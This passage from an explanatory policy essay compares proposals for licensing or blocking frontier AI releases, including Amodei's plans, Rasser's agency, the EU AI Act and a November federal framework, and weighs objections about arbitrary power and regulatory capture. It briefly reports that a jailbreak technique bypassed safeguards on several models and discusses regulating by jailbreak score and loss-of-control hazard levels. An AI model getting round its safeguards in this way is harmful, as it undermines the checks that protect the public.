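| Amodei's June plan | The government, after outside tests | Unacceptable risk in four areas | None set in the essay | Safeguards against arbitrary decisions | Yes, above the thresholds |
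| Rasser's agency | A new federal agency | Four levels of danger | 72 hours, then 30 days | Courts | Yes |
| Toh and Jain's tiers | Independent public bodies | Highest of four ratings | None set | None described | Yes, if countries coordinate |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Breach of the Act or systemic risk | Usually ten working days to respond | EU courts | Yes, on the EU market |

### The case against licensing

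The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects that Commerce acted against Anthropic on a third party's claim, without notice or published criteria. It adds that Commerce took no action against OpenAI, even though the same technique worked on GPT-5.5. The institute warns that any future administration can now use the same tool against a company it dislikes. It also doubts that nationality-based access rules can work for a hosted model, since users can disguise their location and an American can forward the answers to someone abroad.

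Most of R Street's argument is against arbitrary power and would support Rasser's proposal. A written standard, a deadline and a court would deal with the complaints about notice and unequal treatment. R Street itself ends by calling for durable and predictable frameworks. Its point about nationality is still a good reason for a regulator to restrict particular skills or accounts instead of foreigners as a group.

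A more basic objection is that a licensing agency would slow every release to prevent an occasional bad one. In May Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, compared a possible review to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines. *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* opposed that idea and called the June order even worse. It compared the order to the FDA suddenly telling everyone to stop drinking milk without giving a reason.

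Rasser replies that his 30-day review would run mostly alongside tests that developers already do. How much it overlaps with those tests matters a great deal. Suppose a review adds *d* days to every launch and prevents a shutdown of *s* days that would otherwise follow a fraction *q* of launches. Customers lose fewer days with the review only if:

*d* < *q* × *s*

If one launch in ten led to a 19-day shutdown like Fable's, the review would have to add less than two days to each launch to save customers time overall. An extra month of waiting per launch would delay customers far more than the avoided shutdowns would. This comparison leaves out the review's main purpose, which is to prevent attacks, and the value to a business of knowing about a delay in advance. But customer convenience is a poor argument for mandatory review unless nearly all of the review happens before the developer is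 ready to launch.

David Sacks, the former White House adviser, instead accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", in a remark quoted in the same essay. Regulatory capture is when an industry or its biggest companies get the regulator to serve their interests. Sacks blamed Anthropic for state laws that he said were hurting startups. According to the essay, Anthropic may even have seen the June order as a partial victory, since it set a precedent for requiring a licence.

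Anthropic's financial thresholds weaken the accusation, because they would exempt the startups that Sacks wants to protect. The June shutdown also cost the company sales of its best product. But a law could favour companies like Anthropic less directly. A developer that sells only a hosted model can satisfy a regulator by fixing a classifier after launch, while one that publishes weights would have to satisfy the regulator before release. There may be good safety reasons for this difference, but it would burden some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors.

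Rasser argues that the existing system is more open to capture than an agency would be, because one chief executive's private call to a cabinet member set off the June order. This is a persuasive criticism of how that order came about, but it is less convincing as a general defence of agencies, since companies could keep lobbying a permanent agency. The law creating an agency would have to include safeguards against capture.

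### What Congress has in front of it

When Anthropic published its framework in June, it said the power to block a release went beyond existing law and proposals in Congress. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) likewise reported that the ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January, concerns foreign access, not how to judge whether a model is safe.

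States have moved faster, though mostly on disclosure. Amodei lists laws in California, New York and Illinois that Anthropic supported. The company opposes letting a federal law override state rules unless that law is at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework and the override is limited to the specific safety matters the law covers. Without a federal law, a developer might eventually face different release rules in different states, although offering a frontier model in only some states would be impractical.

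*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a federal proposal from November, would borrow from the rules for nuclear sites and laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Federal agencies and national laboratories would have six months to publish AI hazard levels covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the safeguards each level requires. Independent examiners inside the companies would check those safeguards, and companies that hid known risks would face penalties.

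A jailbreak score describes a weakness in a model's safeguards. A hazard level would add how dangerous the model could be without them. A regulator facing the test case could use both, since a broad bypass of a weak model may need only a patch, while even a narrow bypass of a very dangerous one may justify an immediate restriction.

Amodei's November plan is an outline for legislation, not a draft bill. Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* on December 1 that Amodei's proposals had met with "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January, as Parekh notes, but President Trump could veto a bill. He expressly declined to create a licensing requirement in the order he signed in June.
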